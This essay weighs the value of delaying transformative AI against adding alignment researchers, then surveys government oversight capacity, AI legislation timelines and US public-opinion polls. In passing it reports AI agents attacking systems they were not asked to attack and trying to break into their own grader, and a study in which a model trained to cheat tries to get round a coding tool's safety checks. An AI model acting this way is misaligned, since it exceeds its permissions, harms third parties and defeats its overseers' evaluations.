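# What extra time before transformative AI buys besides alignment research

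## How a year of delay is priced in alignment researchers

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. Many people who study AI risk fear that transformative AI will arrive before this research is good enough. Someone who shares this fear can try to add to the research or to delay transformative AI.

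Few actions change only the arrival date of transformative AI or only the number of alignment researchers. A programme that trains young researchers adds to the field, but some of its graduates will take jobs building more capable models, which brings transformative AI a little nearer. A safety technique that makes a chatbot more reliable also makes it sell better. A public warning may slow AI companies down or persuade someone to found another one. To judge such an action, an evaluator has to measure both effects on a single scale, usually by converting time into people. A year of delay means that transformative AI arrives one year later than it otherwise would have, whatever the cause. The exchange rate is the number of added alignment researchers that an evaluator judges as valuable as that year.

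### The simple exchange rate

Suppose that N researchers work on alignment and that T years remain. If a researcher-year is the work of one average alignment researcher in one year, the field will produce N × T researcher-years before transformative AI arrives. A year of delay raises this to N × (T + 1), a gain of N. One more researcher, who starts now and stays to the end, raises it to (N + 1) × T, a gain of T. So k added researchers match the year of delay when k × T = N, which gives

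exchange rate = N / T.

With 1,000 researchers and 5 years left, a year is worth 200 researchers. (Both numbers are an illustration, picked for easy arithmetic.)

At 200 researchers per year of delay, a training programme that adds ten researchers is worth a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days. If the programme also brings transformative AI forward by three weeks, it sets alignment research back on balance. If a year of delay had other benefits worth as much as its benefit to alignment research, it would be worth 400 researchers, and the programme would be worth only about nine days. A few days can decide cases like this, so it matters whether the figure of 200 includes everything a year of delay provides.

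Returns to research surely diminish, but this doesn't change the ratio in the formula, because extra time and extra people add to the same total of researcher-years and so lose value equally. The formula is much more sensitive to how many years are left before transformative AI. For the same field of 1,000 researchers, a year of delay is worth as much as 50 extra researchers if 20 years are left, and 500 if 2 years are left.

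Two other assumptions lower the formula's estimate of how many researchers a year of delay is worth. The first is that the field stays the same size. If it instead grows by 20% a year, it will have about 2,500 people after five years, and a year added at that point will be worth about 500 researchers recruited today. The second is that more people can fully substitute for more time, although some steps in research have to wait for earlier ones. If the field's yearly output grew only with the square root of its headcount, matching a fifth more time would require increasing the headcount by a factor of 1.2 squared, or 44%. A year would then be worth 440 researchers, compared with 200 under the simple formula.

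### The 2022 argument for buying time

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez gave an early and full statement of this reasoning in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. They urged many alignment researchers to switch from alignment research to "buying time". They had in mind outreach to AI companies, tests that reveal dangerous behaviour in a model before its release, and papers that turn abstract worries about AI into experiments. They thought about 20% of alignment researchers were doing such work and recommended raising that to roughly 40–60%.

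Their main argument was that a researcher who delays transformative AI by a year gives a year to everyone in the field, whereas one who does research contributes only one person's work. One reader expressed this as a formula. A person with n years left who does an average amount of alignment work contributes n researcher-years. If that person could instead delay transformative AI by m years, and p people work on alignment, the gain is m × p researcher-years, so delay is the better choice when m × p exceeds n. This is the N/T formula from one person's perspective, with p for N and n for T. In a field of 1,000 people with five years left, someone who spends all five years working on delay breaks even if they achieve a little under two days of it. The reader called the rule naive and noted that it treats the two kinds of work as independent, when each probably helps the other.

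The rule equates two days of delay with five years' work, but it doesn't measure how hard the delay is to achieve. In the discussion of the post, one commenter guessed that about 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, and inferred that attempts at delay would be a hundred times less efficient than alignment research. Another replied that the larger group works against both activities equally, so its size cancels out. That seems right about the value of a year's delay but doubtful about the difficulty of achieving it, because persuading people to hold off probably gets harder as more of them have a stake in carrying on.

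Larsen and colleagues made a rough estimate that also accounted for the effort needed to cause delay. They estimated that an hour an alignment researcher spent on delay would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research in expectation. In a field of 300 researchers, that equals a delay of 18 seconds to a minute for each hour of effort. They described the estimate as conservative and were already revising it, so it can't be relied on heavily. Still, it shows how much they expected the difficulty of causing delay to reduce the multiplier.

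Another of their reasons was that the best alignment researchers might be worth more than 50 to 100 times the median one, so a median researcher who wins a delay gives time to far more productive people. They also argued that a year just before transformative AI is worth more than an ordinary year, because there will be more researchers by then, and they will understand the problem better and know what kind of system they have to align. Those researchers might also have AI assistants that make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable.

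Larsen and colleagues also listed better coordination between companies, weaker racing, and more willingness to pay for costly safety measures as benefits. These come from the actions that buy time, such as meetings between rival companies, and would come even if no delay followed, so they are not uses of extra time that the N/T formula missed. In the post, the year itself is for solving the alignment problem. Larsen and colleagues said that conversations with technical researchers had shaped their thinking and that they had less experience with people who work on governance.

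### The same account in 2026

Heads of AI companies have since taken up the question, which was earlier discussed on a forum, and the answer has changed less than one might expect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

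The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the benefits the co-founder expects for the companies: "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability (the science of what happens inside AI models), and more time for testing. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, explains that operational excellence includes monitoring models, confining them to closed environments, and cleaning up the settings and data used in training. Nearly all of this is alignment research or closely related to it, and a company could do more of it by hiring.

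Ball, who writes a newsletter on how companies document their products, objects that all four produce knowledge that "stays inside the building". She overstates this, since her main example is a study that Anthropic published, about a model its researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. Her narrower complaint is better founded. In the study, a model tries to get round the safety checks in Anthropic's coding tool, and Ball says the tool's security documentation doesn't warn users that this could happen. Research can advance for a year without the people who rely on AI learning much from it.

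After making the case from alignment, Amodei adds one benefit of a different kind, which is that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. He writes that society must have a say in how AI is used.

Law and diplomacy are a large part of Amodei's plan, but mainly as ways to gain time. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the agreement between companies would need an antitrust waiver, and that coordination with China would progress through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The Indian Express quotes a passage in which Amodei also concedes that passing laws takes time, and he concludes that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. One could equally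 conclude that a delay is valuable partly because it gives governments time to pass laws.

His second essay partly does that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. But he also says that the risks depend on the choices of those who build AI and of "the societies that govern it". If so, a year in which societies get better at governing AI reduces the risk in a way that the N/T formula omits.

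### Why someone would count only research

There are decent reasons to leave the formula as it is. Researchers and years can be counted, at least roughly, but nobody has a comparable unit for a better-informed public or a more competent regulator. Adding a guess for each of these to a fairly clean number may make the estimate worse.

The other supposed gains from delay may also turn out to be harms. Replying to Larsen and colleagues, the commenter habryka argued that spreading vague concern about safety doesn't reliably make people slow down or act more sensibly. People might fight over who controls AI, and legislators might write transparency rules that make AI systems less transparent. He also argued that heavy regulation of nuclear plant design did not make nuclear power safer. He admitted that he was writing in haste and overstating some points, and he was criticizing amateur campaigning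 more than government. Even so, anyone who counts growing public concern as a benefit of an extra year has to show that the concern leads to better decisions.

Alignment may be the bottleneck. If nobody knows how to align transformative AI, even a capable regulator has no adequate method to require, and a treaty can only put off the problem. Larsen and colleagues took this view. In their model, most of the danger came from not having a solution, and they would accept a somewhat lower chance that a developer uses a solution in exchange for a higher chance of finding one. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But in the same statement Pachocki asks governments to make international coordination a top priority, so he evidently doesn't think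 research is the only thing lacking.

The bottleneck argument is strong where no solution exists, and weaker where partial solutions exist but developers may not use them. Larsen and colleagues admired one list of safety measures, but estimated that if OpenAI or DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built transformative AI within a few years, the chance of the company using any given measure on the list would be about 20%. Suppose there is a 30% chance of having an adequate measure and a 20% chance that the developer uses it. The chance of both is 6%. Adding ten points to the chance of having a measure raises this to 8%, while adding ten points to the chance of using it raises it to 9%. Laws, public pressure and agreements between rivals mainly affect the chance of use. With these numbers, it would be a mistake to count only research, even though research is badly needed.

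### What the count leaves out

Non-research gains are reductions in risk, or improvements in the outcome, that a year brings by routes other than alignment research. Five of them come up repeatedly:

- Governments can gain the staff, legal powers, information and technical tools to oversee AI developers.
- The public can come to understand what AI systems do and how they fail, and can press for sensible rules.
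- Institutions and the economy can adapt, so that schools, courts, firms and welfare systems meet transformative AI less unprepared.
- Countries can negotiate agreements on AI development and work out how to check that the others keep to them.
- Companies and governments can secure chips, data centres and the files that hold a trained model, so that thieves and saboteurs find them harder to reach.

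Whether a year of delay adds a year's growth to each of these depends on what makes them grow.

Calendar-driven growth comes with the passing of time. A ministry needs months to recruit and a parliament needs months to pass a bill, however fast AI advances, so a year of delay gives them one more year for this work. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello, while AI models have gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

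Exposure-driven growth comes from using deployed AI. Teachers, for example, learn how chatbots affect homework when their pupils use them. Even alignment research grows partly in this way. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment risks in the weak models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The effect of a delay here depends on its form. If companies train new models more slowly and keep selling existing ones, people have longer to learn from those. But if they keep training at full speed and hold back releases, people may know less about advanced AI when transformative AI arrives than they would have without the delay.

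Incident-driven growth follows visible failures. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei gives this incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors as his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. He reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the company. A year without incidents might have produced much less growth.

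Delaying transformative AI can also delay the incidents that prompt governments to act. Suppose that a serious failure would occur in 2029, that transformative AI would arrive in 2031, and that a legislature will act only after the failure. The legislature then has two years to work. If a slowdown moves both events back by a year, it still has two years. It gets a third only if the extra year falls between the failure and the arrival. If companies use the slower pace to prevent the failure, they prevent the damage too, but the legislature never starts work because nothing has prompted it to.

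## Governments' capacity to oversee AI developers

A legislature that starts work after a failure has to do more than pass a law. Governance capacity consists of staff, legal powers, information and technical tools, and each is of little use without the others. An agency can't use its power to inspect a model if none of its staff know how to run the inspection. Skilled inspectors achieve little if companies can refuse them access. Even inspectors with full access can't rule out a danger if nobody has devised a test for it.

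### Why the scarcest part limits the rest

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a US federal law that would require companies to submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, could recommend changes but couldn't block the release. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

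In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that this requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to carry out evaluations allows. If companies release 12 such models a year and CAISI can finish only eight evaluations in time, a third of the models are released unevaluated, although the law covers all of them. Heavier fines for skipping the evaluation wouldn't change that. If companies released twice as many models and CAISI's capacity stayed the same, that share would rise to two-thirds.

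In this example, how a year of delay helps CAISI depends on what causes the delay. If companies slow down to eight releases a year, CAISI can evaluate every model without hiring anyone. If they keep releasing models at the same pace but transformative AI takes longer to arrive, CAISI has to spend the extra year hiring.

Khan suggests that a late agency could get a limited extension, instead of the company getting automatic permission. Companies would then have a reason to want a well-staffed evaluator, since a slow one would hold up their products.

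A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks that at that level of funding, the main limit would be a shortage of experts rather than computing power, because testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Most people who know how to run these tests have worked at the companies CAISI would evaluate, and those companies pay much more. Special hiring rules can bring people in faster, but they don't close the pay gap or stop an evaluator from going easy on a former or future employer.

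The technical tools are further behind. There is no agreed way to measure whether humans could lose control of a system, or how far AI has come in building its own successors. Even simple AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, lack a standard safety test. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes it made while booking. Designing better tests is partly alignment research, so an estimate that adds governance capacity to the value of an extra year should exclude tests already counted in the N/T formula.

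### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025 (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*). The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

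Some of the time spent negotiating the EU AI Act was useful. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. A law finished in 2022 might not have covered the systems most relevant to transformative AI.

American states have been quicker. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, and New York's RAISE Act will have taken just under two. But these laws require less. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for transformative AI, describes both as mainly transparency laws, which make companies publish safety policies much like those they already published voluntarily. California's governor had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and if the count starts with that bill, California took nearly two years. Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026,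 and its audit requirement applies from 2028. Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist yet.

| Measure | Proposed | Applies from | Years | A year of delay lets it apply in time if transformative AI would otherwise arrive between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (transparency) | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1.0 | January 2025 and January 2026 |
| EU AI Act: enforcement against model providers | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5.3 | August 2025 and August 2026 |
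| EU ban on "nudification" apps | November 2025 (the bill that amended the Act) | December 2026 | 1.0 | December 2025 and December 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (transparency) | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 | January 2026 and January 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6.6 | December 2026 and December 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: audits | passed early 2026 | 2028 | about 2 from passage | the start and end of 2027 |
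| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7.3 | August 2027 and August 2028 |

The last column follows from the dates. A one-year delay puts a measure in force in time only if transformative AI would otherwise have arrived in the 12 months before the measure starts. If it would have arrived before then, the measure is still too late, and if it would have arrived after the start date, the extra year gives officials more practice with a measure already in force. Had transformative AI arrived in February 2026, the Commission would have had rules for model providers that it couldn't enforce. A year later it could enforce them, and New York's law would also be in force.

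The time between a law's proposal and its taking effect can include years of bargaining. Lead time excludes that bargaining. It is the minimum time between deciding to adopt a measure and having it work in practice, and it depends on how much people have to build first. The EU's ban on apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent needed little new infrastructure. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the ban was signed into law in July 2026 and started applying on 2 December. Rules for high-risk systems need technical standards and national authorities, and both were late.

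A date in a statute also doesn't guarantee that a measure works. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August.) Some requests concerned models' security and external evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can itself evaluate a model.

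By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. So five years after the proposal, the Commission had the legal power to get information but only a limited ability to verify it.

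### How government AI institutes have grown

Britain, the United States and the EU have all set up bodies to test or oversee advanced AI since late 2023. In May 2024 the European Commission said that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Early in 2025 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who was campaigning for a larger office, counted about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on applying the AI Act. Later that year the office had more than 125 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but still no head of its safety unit or lead scientific adviser. By mid-2026, about two years later than the Commission had said, it had passed 140, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members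 of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models.

These counts may not cover the same posts, but they suggest that the office grew by roughly 40 people a year. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Starting from a unit of 40, the office could reach 160 in about three years if every new recruit joined that work, but much later if only a third did. At this pace, a year of delay gives the EU a few dozen more officials, which is a real gain for a unit of 40 but small compared with the size of the companies it oversees.

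Britain's AI Security Institute grew faster. Voss put its staff at over 150 in early 2025, about five times as many as the EU then had applying its AI Act. Winter and Bullock report that the Conservative and Labour governments both made recruiting researchers from leading AI companies a performance target for the institute. But the EU has stronger legal powers. Britain has no law that obliges companies to submit their models, so the institute depends on their cooperation.

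CAISI, the US center for AI safety, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by La Nación in November 2026. (Winter and Bullock estimate that the British budget is about ten times as large.) In April the US government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute now runs it as well. CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and CAISI's officials have been reporting informally to the White House.

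In October the government was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the move would bring them closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. Critics fear that politicians will tone down unwelcome findings, while others think that being close to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. Either way, CAISI seems weaker after the extra year it had in 2026.

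### Reversals

Governments can also lose powers they have already gained. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Under it, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details but didn't oppose the idea. Some conservatives objected that the rule rested on a law meant for defence production. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department abandoned the rule.

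The EU kept its AI Act but postponed part of it. The Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. It delayed the rules for uses such as recruitment by 16 months and those for AI in products by 12. Legislators passed the amendment in about eight months, after taking more than three years to pass the Act.

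A one-year delay in transformative AI would have offset the postponement of the EU AI Act's product rules, but the recruitment rules would still have lost four months. The postponement did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which matter more for transformative AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the rules were postponed because the technical standards were late and some countries hadn't set up their authorities. Enforcing the rules on the original dates might have produced a lot of paperwork and little oversight. The Commission had wanted to link the new dates to the standards, but the final law fixes them, so companies can't assume another extension.

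On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. An auditor could still find problems unwelcome to a company, but the accord gives the government no right to see the audit and no staff who could judge it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organization, asks what government testing is for if companies run their own evaluations and hire outsiders to do the rest.

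The accord shows how little the US government's oversight of AI developers had grown in three years, though it repeals nothing. Leading AI companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration in 2023 about sharing information and testing their models, and in 2026 they again made voluntary promises, this time to the Trump administration, although their models were far more capable.

### Time or political will

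The British, European and American bodies had the same years to grow but developed very differently. Governments that wanted oversight capacity needed time to build it, but time alone was not enough. The US government didn't want to build it and made little use of the time, so CAISI has less capacity than the British institute.

Even small regulatory tasks can take governments years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but Khan notes that four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents operators must report. AI laws that require companies to report "critical safety incidents" could lead to the same dispute, and an extra year won't help unless someone has the authority and motive to choose a definition.

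Extra time can change political will by allowing more elections to take place. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking an AI bill that she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The new version would require audits where AI systems help to build their successors, and would override only those state laws that are less strict. Meanwhile, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

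Republicans hope to pass their own bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. It would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That would be ten times its present budget. A House committee voted in June to advance a bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

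An extra year that includes an election can therefore bring a large gain, but it can also bring a loss, as the 2024 election did for the reporting rule. Executive orders are easier to lose than statutes, because a new president can revoke an order in a day, while repealing a statute takes another statute. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

Extra time also protects against bad laws. Khan's main worry about OpenAI's blueprint is that Congress could override state laws at once, while the federal tests meant to replace them would take years to develop. If that happened, companies would face less oversight in the first years after the law passed than they did before, because California's rules would be gone and CAISI would not yet be ready to take over.

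### The case for building capacity without slowing AI

Winter and Bullock argue that governments can get much better at overseeing AI while its development continues at full speed. They assume that transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, that nobody yet knows what it will be able to do or which rules would suit it, and that a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight. They also assume that capacity takes years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is clear will have to act before it is ready.

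One proposal is that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later. Companies would report risks to a government office, and employees who did so would have legal protection. Agencies would evaluate models, hire more experts than current rules require, and keep a reserve of people from industry to call on in an emergency. Legislators could write rules that apply only once a stated trigger occurs, and let agencies update the definitions. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed, shows why definitions may need updating. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

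Winter and Bullock think leaving AI to the market works only if AI stays fairly ordinary. Hardly anyone would leave nuclear weapons to the market. A government that hasn't prepared may also react to a shock with harsh or incompetent rules. But they reject strict rules now too, because governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once.

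Winter and Bullock argue that even if officials look for reasons to use their new powers, evaluating models and protecting whistleblowers are hard to abuse, and elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They are more concerned that a government could use AI to entrench itself, so they leave wider emergency powers off their list. They accept that flexible rules give the public less say, but expect a government caught unprepared to act even less democratically. They also argue that private regulators would still need a competent public office to license and supervise them.

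The argument is strongest for reporting rules, which cost companies almost nothing. It is weaker for mandatory evaluation, because an agency that can delay a release will sometimes slow a company down. By June 2026 Amodei had concluded that keeping options open was no longer enough. He wanted outside testing for four kinds of severe risk and government power to block models that fail, and he worried that early policy steps were at least a year behind AI. Winter and Bullock allow for stronger rules once transformative AI is close and the dangers are visible, so they and Amodei disagree largely about whether that moment has come.

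The argument for almost unlimited spending is that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth its cost, given what is at stake. That may be true of money, but experts are scarcer. If an agency hires 20 people who would otherwise have done alignment research, it reduces the number of alignment researchers, unless their new work is also alignment research.

Even if capacity doesn't depend on slowing AI, a year of delay can still help, because capacity takes years to build, as Winter and Bullock also assume. Suppose it takes four. If a government starts today and transformative AI arrives in three years, the government will be ready a year late, and a year of delay would let it be ready in time. If transformative AI is six years away, the government will be ready two years early, and the delay only gives it more experience. If the government waits two years to start and transformative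 AI is three years away, it will be three years late, and a year of delay still leaves it two years late. An early start therefore makes a year of delay more valuable when transformative AI is near and less valuable when it is far off.

A government could also close the one-year gap by building faster. If more money and better hiring rules cut the work from four years to three, they would improve its readiness as much as a year of delay would, without postponing the benefits of AI. The proposed increase for CAISI is about $90 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a whole industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's AI Action Plan have all backed more government evaluation of AI, yet CAISI's budget is still $10 million a year. Any estimate of how much a year of delay adds to governance capacity has to be based on what governments are likely to do with the extra year,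 which may be far less than they could do.

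## Public understanding of AI and its risks

How governments use an extra year depends partly on what voters want. Polls about AI measure four things that news reports often confuse. Awareness is whether people have heard of AI and its dangers. Concern is how much these worry them. Knowledge is whether they roughly understand how AI systems work, what they can do and how they fail. Salience is how much the issue affects their votes. People can have one of these without the others. Someone who has never used a chatbot may fear AI greatly, and an engineer who understands it well may vote mainly on tax policy.

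### From opinion to policy

Awareness matters for policy mainly because people don't worry about dangers they haven't heard of. Concern leads people to support rules, but legislators have little reason to act on that support unless they expect to gain or lose votes over it, which depends on the issue's salience. Knowledge affects which rules people ask for. A worried public that knows little about AI may press for a ban on something harmless as readily as for outside testing of the most capable models.

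In the United States, awareness of AI, concern about it and support for developing it more cautiously are already high. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 76% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support was also high in 2023, when 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to a survey of 1,001 people reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

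Few US voters treat AI as a top political issue. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16. One per cent chose AI, and another 3% put it second. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), conducted in May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts named AI as a top priority for Congress. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to say in their own words what they most wanted candidates to talk about, and AI was not among the answers given by at least 4%.

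Out of 100 voters, roughly 86 want safety standards, but only about four rank AI among their top two issues. A legislator who votes against the standards risks few votes beyond those four. Congressional staff also seem to expect AI to affect few votes. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior staffers expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters in the midterms, while 93% named the cost of living.

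Most voters in the exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote, so the salience of AI may have risen sharply over the summer. But people are more likely to say that an issue matters when asked about it alone than when they choose from a list that includes issues like food prices. Just before the election, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were still voters' top issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people can oppose because of noise or electricity bills without having any view on whether humans could lose control of AI. In Annenberg's survey, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same.

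### What has moved, and how fast

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare, because most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time. For each series below, pollsters asked the same question at least twice. All the series cover the United States, so their rates of change may not hold in Europe or China.

Pew has the longest of them. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of six surveys, the latest of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. The share who are more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. (The 2021 question had a longer introduction, so December 2022 is the safer starting point.)

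Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who say it does fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asks a similar question about people's day-to-day lives, found that the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 63% of 1,001 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years before.

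| Measure | Series and answer | Earlier | Latest | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Annenberg Public Policy Center: has heard at least a moderate amount | 78% (February–March 2026) | 76% (June–July 2026) | period too short |
| Concern | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (June 2026) | +4 points, all of it by August 2023 |
| Concern | Gallup: more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 39% (2026) | about 0 |
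| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 53% (September 2026) | +6 points, all of it by March 2026 |
| Concern | Fox News: extremely or very worried | 56% (2023) | 63% (December 2025) | +3.5 points |
| Concern about jobs | Pew Research Center: AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +4 points |
| Knowledge, self-rated | Gallup: somewhat or extremely knowledgeable | 64% (2024) | 70% (2026) | +3 points |
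| Knowledge, self-rated | Quinnipiac University Poll: knows a great deal or a good amount | 47% (April 2025) | 45% (March 2026) | −2 points |
| Salience | Echelon Insights: AI is the biggest issue | – | 1% (June 2026) | unknown |

Salience has no trend because pollsters have only lately thought to measure it. Navigator's list of issues didn't include AI until May 2026.

The knowledge figures are also weak evidence, because they record what people think they know. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may feel well informed but not know how its developers trained it. Gallup's questions on whether AI does particular tasks worse than people are a better clue. Between 2023 and 2026, while AI systems improved greatly, the share who said so fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, or about two points a year.

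### Time, use or events

Pew's figure for concern about AI rose 14 points in less than eight months and then stayed level for three years. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and those eight months included the publicity that followed and the warnings that well-known researchers gave in spring 2023. These events, rather than the passage of time alone, seem to have caused the jump.

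AI use kept growing in 2025. NORC (2026), a research institute, found that the share of people using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 15% in April to 21% in November, while the share who had never used it fell from about half to 38%. Pew's overall figure hardly changed.

Concern has changed more within some age groups than it has on average, though. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Most young adults use chatbots, and they are as likely to think the tools hurt their creativity as help it. Using them may have taught young adults something that older people haven't learned. Young adults also have more reason to fear for their careers, and 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up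 from 61% two years earlier.

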